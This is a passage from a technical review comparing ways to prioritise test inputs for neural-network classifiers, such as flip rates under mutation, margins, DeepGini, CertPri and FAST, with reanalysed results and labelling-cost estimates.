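| Reference model | Its error rate | Share of photographs on which they disagree | Tested model wrong when they disagree | Tested model wrong when they agree |
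|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before compression | 8% | 3% | 83% | 7.7% |
| Random mutant | 12% | 5% | 30% | 8.9% |
| Earlier model, before fine-tuning | 20% | 15% | 17% | 8.8% |
| Earlier model, before fine-tuning | 20% | 11% | 5% | 10.7% |

In this example, a disagreement with the uncompressed original is very strong evidence of a failure, because the two models disagree on 300 of the 10,000 photographs and 250 of those are failures. But the compressed classifier shares its other 750 failures with the original, and comparing predicted classes can't reveal them.

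The formula also helps to explain GraphPrior's success, at least for two classes. The reference can be a majority vote instead of a single model, and a vote among many separately trained networks is often more accurate than any one of them. When it is, an item that flips on most of the mutants is more likely to be wrong than right. A vote among mutants with damaged weights is less likely to improve on the original model.

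Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) designed *MetaSel* for fine-tuned models, which engineers make by training an existing model further on a small set of examples from a new setting. A hospital might take a skin classifier developed elsewhere and fine-tune it on photographs from its own cameras. The researchers reason that the original and fine-tuned models will behave alike on most inputs and differ where fine-tuning has moved the decision boundary. They expect more errors on the inputs where the two differ.

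The last two rows of the table show that this doesn't follow automatically. Fine-tuning is supposed to change predictions, and in the new setting most of the changes should be corrections. With these error rates, a disagreement makes a failure more likely only if the two models disagree on more than 12.5 percent of the photographs. Below that, most disagreements are corrected mistakes, and failures are less likely than average on those photographs. A tester who checked the photographs on which the models disagree might therefore do worse than one who chose photographs at random.

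Instead of using a simple rule, MetaSel trains a separate model to estimate the chance that the fine-tuned version is wrong. This model learns from the outputs of the original and fine-tuned versions and the differences between them. Because it uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, it can also distinguish narrow disagreements from wide ones.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested MetaSel on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, with weak, medium and strong differences between the old setting and the new one. They compared it with ten other methods, including DeepGini, margin, top probability, three kinds of surprise adequacy and two other learned rankers, at budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the test set. For the hospital's pool, that would be 100 to 1,000 photographs. MetaSel consistently found the most failures. Its average gain over whichever method most often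 came second ranged from 28.46 to 56.18 percent. If that method found 50 failures, a gain of that size would mean finding roughly 64 to 78. The second-best method changed from one model and budget to another, so it is hard for a tester to choose a good alternative in advance.

This result is stronger than PriCod's because the budgets are small and the competitors include learned rankers. It suggests that the earlier version of a model is worth keeping for testing. *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (2024) applies a similar idea to the training process. Its ranker uses how a network's behaviour on each input changed during training, and it beat seven other methods on eight subjects.

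Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not compare MetaSel with PRIMA, so their results do not show whether the earlier version is a better reference than a set of mutants. They explain that running every unlabelled input through every mutant would have taken too long in a study that already needed about 39 days of computing. They cite measurements on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where PRIMA took 50 times as long as distance-based surprise adequacy, itself one of the slowest methods in their study. They also cite a finding that DeepGini consistently did better than PRIMA, the reverse of what PRIMA's developers had reported.

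## Does flip-based selection find more failures than random sampling?

On ordinary inputs, methods that use flips have nearly always found more failures than random sampling. How much the flips contribute is less clear, because most of these methods also use labelled examples or class probabilities. The evidence from attacked inputs is much weaker. Random sampling is also easy to beat. Selecting by margin takes only one run of the model and usually does better than random sampling, so a method that needs hundreds of extra runs should beat random sampling by a lot.

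### What a random order scores

Some studies include no random ordering, but its expected score is easy to calculate. A random order has an average APFD of 0.5 in any pool. For RAUC-n, which counts only the first n inputs, suppose the model is wrong on a share f of the pool. After i inputs, a random order has found f × i failures on average. A perfect order has found i, provided that the pool contains at least n failures. Adding these up over the first n inputs gives:

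expected RAUC-n = f(1 + 2 + … + n) / (1 + 2 + … + n) = f

A random order therefore scores 0.10 for a model that is wrong on 10 percent of its inputs, and 0.05 for the hospital's skin classifier if it is wrong on 5 percent of the photographs.

If the pool has fewer than n failures, the perfect order lists them all before position n. The random score then rises above f but stays below n/N, where N is the pool size. With 10,000 photographs and fewer than 100 failures, a random order would average less than 0.01 on RAUC-100.

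### Flips alone

The most direct evidence on ordinary errors dates from 2018. In the mMutant study, Wang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 for model flip rates on photographs. An AUROC of A means that the average failure has a share 1 − A of the correct predictions ahead of it in the ranking. In a pool with error rate f, that gives:

APFD = 1 − f/2 − (1 − A)(1 − f)

The photograph network had an error rate of 9.5 percent, so ordering its inputs by flip rate would give an APFD of about 0.88. A random order would give 0.5 and a perfect one 0.95.

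GraphPrior's plain flip count also beat random order comfortably, but with separately trained networks instead of slightly changed copies.

In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) tested a score similar to a flip rate. They ran each image through 50 mutants of the model, each made by switching off a random set of neurons, and recorded the class each mutant predicted. Their Kullback-Leibler score measures how far those 50 predictions are from an even split between the classes. With ten classes, the score is ln 10, or about 2.30, if all the mutants predict the same class, and 0 if the predictions are evenly split. If 40 mutants predict one class and 10 predict another, it is about 1.80. The method selects the images with the lowest scores first.

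Unlike the model flip rate, the Kullback-Leibler score ignores the original network's prediction. If all 50 mutants agreed on a class that the original did not predict, the model flip rate would be 100 percent, but the score would rank the image last. That should be rare when the mutants differ only slightly from the original.

Ma and colleagues used one network for small colour photographs and another for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. Both were 92 to 93 percent accurate. The score's correlation with whether the prediction was correct was 0.47 on the photographs and 0.48 on the clothes, compared with about zero for a random score. At these error rates, this means wrong predictions scored about 1.8 standard deviations lower than correct ones on average. Accuracy was lowest on the most suspicious tenth of the images and rose steadily as less suspicious ones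 were added.

The mutants' votes clearly ranked failures better than chance, but the study's only direct comparison with random selection measured accuracy after retraining. After three rounds of adding 5,000 pictures of clothes to the training data, accuracy had risen by about 2.2 points when the pictures were chosen by uncertainty score and by about 1.5 points when they were chosen at random.

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues attacked 100 images from each collection step by step. For each image, they kept the altered copy that finally fooled the network and the copy from the step before, which the network still classified correctly. None of their scores separated the two groups well. They attribute this to the artificial noise in both copies, but the copies also lie just on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a measure of closeness to the boundary does not show which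 side is wrong.

### A trial on attacked images

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) ranked attacked images by model flips alone and included random selection as a comparison. The method is for models whose weights the tester cannot see. It trains a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate the model's predictions, adding training examples where the two disagree. It then mutates the surrogate and uses the same kind of sequential test as mMutant to select images whose predictions flip on unusually many mutants. A flip shows only that an image is close to the surrogate's decision boundary, which may not match the real model's.

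The experiments tested two networks on images of digits and two on images of clothes, with two attacks and three kinds of mutant, for 24 combinations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixels in one step, while the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few influential ones. The score was the number of failures selected divided by the maximum possible for a selection of that size.

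| Attack | Combinations | Flips beat random selection |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 11 |
| JSMA | 12 | 5 |
| Both | 24 | 16 |

Flip-based selection scored 0.911 on average, compared with 0.890 for random selection, but on JSMA images it lost to random selection more often than it won. This contradicts Rahman and Eisty's statement that their method consistently surpasses the alternatives. The order of the images within each selection was no better than chance, with an APFD between 0.494 and 0.505.

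The figures are also hard to trust. One random selection scored 1.058, although the maximum is 1. The other random scores are too high for the reported failure rates. For example, one digit network misclassified 42 percent of the FGSM images, and random selection scored 0.871. At that failure rate, a random selection can score 0.871 only if it includes about 87 percent of the pool. Any selection that large must contain at least 69 percent of the failures, but another method in the same row scored 0.18 with a selection of the same size. Either the failure rates or the scores must be wrong, so this trial is very weak evidence for or against flips.

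A brief search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that ranked ordinary inputs by flip rate alone and compared the result with random sampling.

### Rankers that use flips with other features

PRIMA's mean RAUC-100 on classifiers was 0.888. If the models were 90 percent accurate and each pool had at least 100 failures, a random order would have scored 0.10, and PRIMA would have put nearly nine times as many failures near the front of the list. Some pools probably had higher failure rates, since some of the models had learned from partly wrong labels. But the conclusion that PRIMA beats random sampling doesn't depend much on the assumed accuracy, because a random order would match PRIMA's average only if the models were wrong on 88.8 percent of their inputs.

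Li and colleagues later tested PRIMA independently on three image collections. They used ordinary test images, images corrupted by effects such as blur and bad weather, and an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images. The table gives PRIMA's APFD.

| Images | Model's accuracy on ordinary images | Ordinary | Corrupted | Half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 92.5% | 0.854 | 0.549 | 0.595 |
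| Photographs | 80.3% | 0.700 | 0.664 | 0.564 |
| House numbers | 95.4% | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.586 |

PRIMA beat the random average of 0.5 in all nine cases. The size of its lead is limited because the maximum APFD is 1 − f/2, where f is the fraction of predictions in the pool that are wrong. If half are wrong, the maximum is 0.75. For the ordinary images, the models' accuracies give maximums of 0.96 on clothes, 0.90 on photographs and 0.98 on house numbers, so PRIMA achieved about 77, 50 and 68 percent of the possible improvement over random order.

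MLPrior did well in its developers' tests but was less reliable in an independent comparison by Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*. They trained five kinds of classifier on four datasets, then retrained each classifier after changing the data, the features or the preprocessing. They counted only regression faults, meaning records that the old version classified correctly and the new version got wrong.

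MLPrior's average APFD was about 0.83 on bank marketing records, 0.68 on hospital readmissions and 0.57 on credit-card defaults, compared with about 0.5 for random order. For one decision tree on the credit-card data, MLPrior scored 0.492 and random order 0.502. This task was harder than the one MLPrior was built for, because its ranker targets all wrong predictions, including those that both versions get wrong.

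Srinivasan and Raphael's own method, RiskBlend, had an average APFD between 0.86 and 0.96 on the four collections and beat random order in all 80 combinations of data, update and classifier. The most useful of its four signals was boundary shift, which includes whether the predicted class flipped between the two versions. Removing it lowered the APFD by 0.03 to 0.07.

That success follows partly from the definition of a regression fault. If the old version was right and the new one is wrong, they must have predicted different classes, so every regression fault is a flip. A tester could check all the flipped records first, in random order, and find every regression fault among them. If a share d of the records flip, this method has an APFD of 1 − d/2.

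If the two versions are equally accurate and there are only two classes, the update corrects as many predictions as it breaks, so d is twice the rate of regression faults. The regression fault rate averaged about 3.6 percent on the bank data and 14 percent on the credit-card data, so a plain list of flips would score about 0.96 and 0.86. RiskBlend scored 0.956 and 0.860, so it may have added very little to such a list, although Srinivasan and Raphael did not test one.

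A hospital that has just updated its skin classifier can compare the two versions' predictions with almost no effort, and this narrows the search for new mistakes far more than random sampling does. As with compressed models, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

### Other signs of closeness to the boundary

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks*, report some of the largest gains over random selection, but they were looking for the images an attacker could most easily turn into wrong predictions, not for ordinary failures.

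They ranked images by formulas that use the class probabilities from a single run. The main formula sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and adds up the gaps between neighbours, dividing the first gap by 1, the second by 2 and so on. A digit with probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and 0 for the other classes, scores 0.63 + 0.17/2 + 0.01/3, or about 0.72. Images with the lowest scores rank first. The first gap is the margin, so the score is roughly the margin plus small corrections.

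To test the ranking, Zhang and colleagues altered four pixels at a time and counted how many altered copies they had to try before one fooled the network. They compared the top 1,000 images in the ranking with 1,000 random ones, for two networks and four image collections. For one network on pictures of clothes, the top-ranked images needed 1.83 tries on average and the random ones 488. Across all the networks, collections and formulas, the ranking reduced the average number of tries by 80 to 99.7 percent. (The text of the paper gives 30 to 60 percent instead, in a passage that names an unrelated tool, so it was probably left over from another paper.)

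These averages exaggerate the difference between typical images. An image that flips in 1 of every 1,000 copies takes about 1,000 tries to flip, so a few very stable images can dominate the random group's average. More importantly, a low number of tries does not mean that the original prediction was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that class probabilities predict which inputs will flip, but it does not show whether inputs that flip are more often failures.

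There is much better evidence that selecting inputs with small margins finds ordinary failures. In tests by Li and colleagues, ranking by margin had an APFD between 0.77 and 0.91 on six collections of ordinary images and texts. But on collections of clothes, photographs and house numbers in which half the images had been attacked, it scored between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as random ordering. Several of the attacks can push an image well past the boundary, so many of the wrong predictions probably had large margins.

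### A replication on models of code

Most of these results come from small image networks. Asgari and colleagues checked whether similar findings hold for language models that classify code. They used 17 fine-tuned models and three tasks:

- **Clone detection:** deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (3 models, 415,416 pairs).
- **Vulnerability detection:** deciding whether a piece of code has a security hole (5 models, 2,732 pieces).
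- **Technical debt:** finding shortcuts in code that its developers have admitted to (9 models, 1,255 pieces).

They combined seven risk scores, including the margin, with twelve sampling methods, and added simple random sampling as a thirteenth. They repeated every combination 30 times for each model. The table gives the results for the margin with a budget of 200. The last three columns show the typical error, in percentage points, when estimating the model's accuracy from the sample.

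| Sampling strategy | Failures: clones | Failures: debt | Failures: vulnerabilities | Error: clones | Error: debt | Error: vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 40.6 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| RHC | 91.5 | 101.8 | 93.9 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepEST | 76.6 | 101.9 | 94.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Balanced PPS | 60.2 | 100.5 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Systematic PPS | 59.6 | 100.5 | 89.5 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
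| Stratified random | 51.1 | 91.1 | 78.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 2-UPS | 51.0 | 100.5 | 89.3 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| MCUCB | 45.9 | 91.0 | 82.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| SUPS | 44.9 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| GBS | 42.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| KCenterHT | 42.1 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pivotal | 41.9 | 70.3 | 59.7 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| D²Strat | 41.0 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

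RHC sampling draws inputs at random but gives those with small margins a higher chance of being picked. It found more than twice as many failures as simple random sampling in clone detection, but only 28 percent more in technical debt and 22 percent more in vulnerability detection. DeepEST, which also adjusts the chances as it samples, did about as well as RHC on the last two tasks. Across all tasks and budgets from 50 to 800, these two strategies ranked highest for finding failures, and the margin and top probability were the best risk scores to use with them.

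The gains were smaller partly because the models for those two tasks were wrong so often. Random sampling already found a failure in about 39 percent of vulnerability checks and 40 percent of technical debt checks, so no method could have found much more than two and a half times as many.

The gain is much larger when failures are rare. One of the three clone detection models, ModernBERT, is 99 percent accurate, so a random sample of 200 inputs would contain about 2 failures. RHC found at least 82 failures on each model if its reported count, 91.5 with a spread of 8.1, is a mean and standard deviation across the three models. Asgari and colleagues label their counts as medians with interquartile ranges, but the counts for random sampling closely match the means and standard deviations expected from the models' accuracies.

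Several strategies did no better than random sampling at finding failures. Two of them, KCenterHT and D²Strat, divide the inputs into groups by risk and sample from each group, so they are designed to represent the whole pool rather than concentrate on likely failures. On every task, the number of failures they found was within about two of random sampling's. But they gave the best accuracy estimates overall and were the only strategies in the table that beat simple random sampling at estimation on all three tasks.

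Pivotal sampling is supposed to favour risky inputs in the same proportions as systematic PPS, so the two should find about the same number of failures on average. But on two of the tasks, pivotal sampling found about 30 fewer failures than systematic PPS, and also fewer than random sampling. This suggests an error in the implementation of either pivotal sampling or systematic PPS.

The choice of risk score mattered as much as the strategy. With distance-based surprise adequacy, MCUCB found 126 failures on the technical debt task, the most of any combination. But RHC with the same score found only 68 failures in vulnerability detection, compared with 77 for random sampling. The margin score gave steadier results, and RHC with that score beat random sampling on every task.

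Asgari and colleagues found no systematic trade-off between finding failures and estimating accuracy, but the strategies that found the most failures estimated accuracy worse. RHC's estimates were off by 10 to 14 points, even after weighting to correct for the uneven chances of selection. A hospital that wanted a balance between the two goals could use SUPS, which draws each input with a probability proportional to its risk score and may draw the same one twice. With the margin as the risk score, SUPS found about 10 percent more failures than random sampling and estimated accuracy about as well.

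None of the thirteen strategies simply took the 200 inputs with the smallest margins, though doing so might have found even more failures. The study also did not test flips, so it supports flip-based selection only to the extent that selecting by flips yields the same inputs as selecting by small margins.

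## Do flips find failures that a confidence score misses?

Measuring a flip rate takes hundreds of extra model runs per input, while a confidence score comes from the same run as the prediction. The extra runs are worthwhile only if they find failures that the margin ranks low, such as a malignant lesion that the skin classifier calls benign with 99 percent confidence. When the decision boundary is straight, flips select the same photographs as the margin, so the extra runs add nothing.

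Most of the evidence compares how many failures two rankings find in total. This doesn't directly measure how many failures one ranking finds that the other misses, because two rankings could each find 80 failures with 200 labels and have only 40 in common. On ordinary inputs, the totals show no gain from counting flips under dropout, but some gain from other ways of using a model's reaction to small changes.

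### DeepGini as the standard baseline

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini mainly against neuron coverage, which favors inputs that activate parts of the network other inputs have not. They rescaled APFD so that a perfect order scores 1 and a random order about 0.5. On 10,000 digits, DeepGini scored 0.984 and the best other method scored 0.658. Of the other methods that finished, the slowest took more than nine hours.

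Some of those rivals may have looked worse than they were. One coverage measure scored 0.023, so far below random that reversing its order would have given a nearly perfect ranking. A later replication scored it at about 0.50 on digits, so the original figure may reflect how the software ordered ties.

The trial included no flip-based method and no other confidence score. Feng and colleagues called entropy almost equivalent to DeepGini and preferred DeepGini because it is simpler to compute. Their results therefore show that a confidence score beats coverage, but not that DeepGini is the best confidence score. DeepGini still became the usual baseline, probably because it needs no labels and almost no computing. The PRIMA, GraphPrior, MLPrior and MetaSel papers all compare their methods with it. Uncertainty is still a key objective in test selection, according to *SETS A Simple yet Effective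 DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026).

### The replication

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 methods on digits, clothes, small photographs and film reviews. They trained 100 networks for each collection because chance in training can change which method performs best. They also replaced the attacked images in the original trial with corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images. Attacked images often lie just across the decision boundary, where the network gives its top classes similar scores, which is what a confidence score detects. On digits, DeepGini scored more than 0.98 with attacked images in the original trial but only 0.88 with corrupted ones.

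DeepGini again beat the coverage and surprise measures. On digits, it scored 0.982 in about one second, while distance-based surprise adequacy scored 0.925 in 1,060 seconds. But DeepGini was not significantly better than entropy or plain top probability.

Weiss and Tonella did not test PRIMA or any method that changes the input, but one of their 39 methods is almost a model flip rate. It runs the model on each input 200 times with dropout on and scores the input by the share of runs that disagree with the most common class. A model flip rate differs only in comparing each run with the original model's prediction. The table gives the method's APFD on the three collections where they ran it.

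| Test inputs | DeepGini | Top probability | Margin | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.974 |
| Digits, corrupted ones added | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.906 |
| Clothes | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| Clothes, corrupted ones added | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.731 |
| Film reviews | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.604 |
| Film reviews, corrupted ones added | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.566 |

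On ordinary inputs, 200 extra runs made the ranking worse in all three cases. It worsened most on film reviews, where the average failure came about 1,300 places later per 10,000 reviews. Ties at zero may partly explain this.

Corrupted images are the exception, where dropout ranked failures earlier than the margin did. With corrupted digits in the pool, the average failure came about 200 places earlier per 10,000 images. This fits the idea that probabilities become less trustworthy when inputs differ from the training data. But the gain on clothing images was much smaller, and on corrupted reviews dropout did much worse than the margin.

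In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) also tried dropout, with 50 runs per input. They averaged the probabilities instead of counting classes, which avoids most ties. Over eight image networks, dropout scored 0.823 on ordinary images and DeepGini scored 0.830. Both scored 0.712 on corrupted images. Dropout took about 19 minutes per 10,000 images, while DeepGini took less than five seconds.

### Borrowing confidence from the neighbours

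Simple scores can do better without extra runs of the model. In *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023) average each input's class probabilities with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, giving half the weight to the input and half to the neighbours together.

In one of their examples, a network classified a picture of a horse as a bird with 99 percent confidence. Its DeepGini score would be about 0.02, near the bottom of any list. The network classified the five nearest pictures as horses, each with at least 99 percent confidence. Averaging gives "bird" and "horse" about 50 percent each, which raises the DeepGini score to about 0.5.

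This is close to a flip test in which real pictures replace altered copies. The tester has already run the model on those pictures, so the only extra work is finding the neighbours. Bao and colleagues tried two measures of similarity, one using features from the network under test and the other using features from a separate network trained without labels. The table gives the APFD of DeepGini with each measure, averaged over three networks per collection.

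| Collection | DeepGini alone | With the network's own features | With a separate network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.933 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| Clothes | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Small photographs | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.748 |
| House numbers | 0.842 | 0.884 | 0.851 |
| Larger photographs | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.703 |

Both versions helped on average in every collection, but which one did better varied, so a tester might not know in advance which to use. At small budgets, the better version found between 4 and 32 percent more failures than plain confidence scores. At least one version also beat TestRank, a ranker that learns from thousands of labelled inputs, on 12 of the 15 networks. Bao and colleagues did not test a flip-based method, so a tester who wants to justify using flips now has to show that they outperform a stronger baseline than DeepGini.

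### Measuring sensitivity instead of flips

A model can react strongly to a small change without changing its predicted class. Two methods from 2023 measure that reaction directly, which avoids having thousands of inputs tied at zero flips.

Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *CertPri*, estimate how far an input would have to move for the model to become more confident in the class it already predicts. They reason that a wrong prediction needs only a small push towards higher confidence, while a correct one is already stable and needs a larger push. If p is the top probability, the target is:

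t = min(p × [1 + ln(1 + p)], 1)

A prediction at 60 percent has a target of 88 percent, and any prediction above about 66 percent has a target of 100 percent. The movement cost is the gap t − p divided by the fastest rate at which that gap changes near the input. CertPri estimates this rate from gradients at 60 random nearby points, then ranks the inputs with the lowest movement cost first.

A short calculation shows how different this is from a margin. Suppose a two-class model has a score that changes by at most g per unit of movement, and take the rate of change at the input itself. For any p above 0.66, the gap is 1 − p and it changes at a rate of p(1 − p)g, so:

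movement cost = 1/(p × g)

CertPri's cost is 1.43/g at 70 percent confidence and 1.01/g at 99 percent, where g is the steepness of the score around the input. The ranking therefore depends mostly on g. Confidence has only a small effect, which puts the more confident prediction first. In the simple skin classifier with a straight boundary, g is the same everywhere, so photograph B, at 90 percent, would rank slightly ahead of photograph A, at 52.5 percent, which would be a bad ranking. But in a real network g varies, so CertPri can flag a confident prediction that a confidence score would never flag.

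Zheng and colleagues tested it on 44 classification sets. The table gives RAUC-100. The last three rows overlap because the black-box and mislabelled sets are among the 20 without attacks.

| Test inputs | DeepGini | PRIMA | CertPri |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 sets | 0.615 | 0.679 | 0.821 |
| 12 sets, half standard attacks | 0.819 | 0.938 | 0.922 |
| 12 sets, half attacks on the ranking methods | 0.422 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
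| 20 sets without attacks (calculated from the rows above) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Black-box image sets | 0.650 | 0.422 | 0.811 |
| One model trained on mislabelled clothes | 0.502 | 0.995 | 0.977 |

The overall average overstates CertPri's advantage. In 12 of the sets, Zheng and colleagues altered half of the images to defeat surprise measures, confidence scores or PRIMA, but none of these attacks targeted CertPri. On the 20 sets without attacks, which are a fairer comparison, CertPri still leads DeepGini by about 0.15.

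In the black-box sets, the tester sees only the model's outputs, so PRIMA can change the input but not the model. With this restriction, PRIMA did much worse than DeepGini, even though it had learned from labelled failures. The two averages aren't perfectly matched, because PRIMA's includes a steering task to which DeepGini does not apply. The result agrees with the earlier sign that PRIMA gets little from input flips.

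The best evidence that sensitivity can reveal confident failures comes from an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues poisoned the training data with mislabelled clothes so that the network would mistake pullovers for coats. DeepGini found only about half as many failures as CertPri near the front of the list, and CertPri, unlike PRIMA, used no labelled failures. However, the experiment covers only one model, and the researchers planted its fault.

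Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, measure changes inside the network. Their method, NSS, makes one altered copy of each image, for example by rotating or blurring it, and adds up how much each neuron's output changes. It counts only the tenth of neurons that react most strongly across the pool of images. If one of these neurons goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and another from 0.5 to 0.3, the image scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. NSS selects the images with the highest scores first.

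When each method selected 5 percent of the pool, an average of 74 percent of NSS's selections were failures, compared with 56 percent for DeepGini and 25 percent for random selection. NSS did best on seven of the eight networks and nearly tied on the other. It took only 5 to 10 seconds longer than DeepGini. Huang and colleagues did not test PRIMA.

A gain of 18 points is large, but every image in the pool had been shifted, rotated, blurred or otherwise altered, and NSS used the same kinds of alteration to compute its score. NSS may therefore have partly detected which images were most degraded. In a further test, all the images in a pool had the same alteration at the same strength, and NSS still beat random selection. That weakens the objection, but the test did not include DeepGini. It is still unknown whether NSS would beat DeepGini on a hospital's unaltered photographs.

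### Removing misleading features

FAST, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, changes the model instead of the input. It works on the features computed by one of the network's last layers:

1. For each class, take training images that the network classified correctly with high confidence.
2. Switch off one feature at a time and measure how far the average confidence falls.
3. Mark the few percent of features that matter least for that class.
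4. For each new input, switch off the marked features for its predicted class, recalculate the probabilities and compute DeepGini from them.

The reasoning is that features that contribute nothing to correct predictions can still add confidence to wrong ones. Switching these features off should leave most correct predictions unchanged but lower the model's confidence in some errors it had been confident about.

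| Images | DeepGini | Margin | Neighbour averaging | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.854 |
| Corrupted | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.736 |

FAST beat DeepGini on all eight networks, for both kinds of image. The gain in APFD was small, but at small budgets FAST found about 14 percent more failures than plain confidence scores. On film reviews and spoken commands, its lead in APFD was only about 0.01. Chen and colleagues did not test PRIMA.

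FAST in effect uses one carefully chosen mutant per class, whereas dropout uses many random ones. In the same trial, FAST did better than DeepGini on ordinary images and dropout did slightly worse, so the choice of what to change may matter more than the number of mutants. FAST generally worked well when it removed between 3 and 10 percent of features, but removing many more also lowered confidence in correct predictions and made the ranking worse.

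### What the extra runs cost and what they save

Suppose the hospital pays a dermatologist $5 per label and rents a graphics processor for 93 cents an hour. It makes 200 altered copies of each of its 10,000 photographs and runs the model on every copy, which adds 2 million runs. The table compares three models. The estimate for the middle one uses the speed that Zheng and colleagues measured for a 101-layer image network, and the estimate for the last uses the price of GPT-5.2 labels from the TikTok study.

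| Model | Cost of one run | Cost of 2 million runs | Labels for the same money at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.3 milliseconds | $0.16 | less than 1 |
| Large image network | 83 milliseconds | $43 | 9 |
| Large language model | 0.108 cents | $2,156 | 431 |

The saving depends on how many more failures flips find than the margin does. Suppose the margin finds 80 failures with 200 labels, and one in four of the next photographs on its list is also a failure. If flips also found 80 with 200 labels, they would save nothing. If they found 88, the hospital would need about 32 more labels to match that with the margin. Those labels would cost $160, so flips would save money with either image model but not with the language model.

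At 8.3 cents a label, the 32 labels are worth $2.66, so flips would be worth their cost only with the small classifier. With the language model, labelling the entire pool would cost $830, less than half the cost of the flips.

For small classifiers, then, the cost of running the model is a weak objection to flips. It matters more whether flips find failures that small margins miss, which the hospital can check on its old labelled test set before paying for new labels. Among the half of the photographs with the largest margins, it would check whether the model is wrong more often on those that flip than on those that don't. If so, it could reserve part of its budget for confident predictions that flip. Running flips only on photographs with small margins would save money, but would leave out the confident failures that flips are supposed to find.

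### When the system returns only a label

Some systems return only a predicted class, such as "benign" or "malignant", so a tester has no probabilities from which to compute a margin or DeepGini. FAST and NSS need access to the network's internals, and the black-box version of CertPri needs probabilities to estimate its gradients. The input flip rate needs only predicted classes, so a tester can still use it. The alternative is often random sampling.

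The number of copies the hospital can afford then depends on the price per prediction. If a supplier charged 1 cent per prediction, 200 copies of all 10,000 photographs would cost $20,000, the price of 4,000 labels. The hospital could instead make 20 copies of each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs for $200. At an error rate of 5 percent, about 50 of those photographs would be failures. With so few copies, though, many of the photographs would tie at zero flips.

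Another option would be to adapt the neighbour method and count how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours get a different predicted class. This requires no further predictions from the supplier, but it does require a separate network to measure similarity. Bao and colleagues used probabilities throughout, so it is unknown how well counting predicted classes would work.

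## Which failures does boundary selection miss, and what does it distort?

Selecting inputs by flips or small margins concentrates the labelling budget near the decision boundary. This leaves most of the confident predictions unchecked, including wrong ones, and uses some labels on predictions that look doubtful but are correct. The failures found may be near-copies of each other, and the failure rate among the checked inputs is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole pool. Each problem can be at least partly remedied, but doing so usually means finding fewer failures.

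### Confident errors and doubtful-looking correct predictions

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, built test images to mislead selection methods. They used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changed the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of ordinary test images and kept the most promising versions. Some images were meant to be classified correctly but with low confidence. On the ten-class datasets, this meant a top probability of at most 50 percent, with the second class no more than 1 percentage point behind. Other images were meant to be misclassified with high confidence, with a probability above 95 percent for a wrong class.

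The experiment covered ten networks and five image collections. The budget was 10 percent of each test set, and Hu and colleagues added an equal number of built images to the pool. The middle columns of the table show the number of failures found as a share of the maximum the budget allowed.

| Method | Ordinary pool | Doubtful correct images added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
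| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0% |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Dropout disagreement | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1% |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 0.61 | 0.16 | 9% |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7% |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 9% |

When the pool included images that the model classified correctly but with low confidence, selecting by top probability did worse than random selection. The journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reports the same maximum drop of 86.85 percent.

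For confidence scores, these results follow almost entirely from how Hu and colleagues built the images. An image whose top two probabilities are within 1 point comes near the front of any list sorted by margin, so a thousand such images can use up a budget of 1,000. The experiment shows how much harm these images could do, but not how common they are in a real pool.

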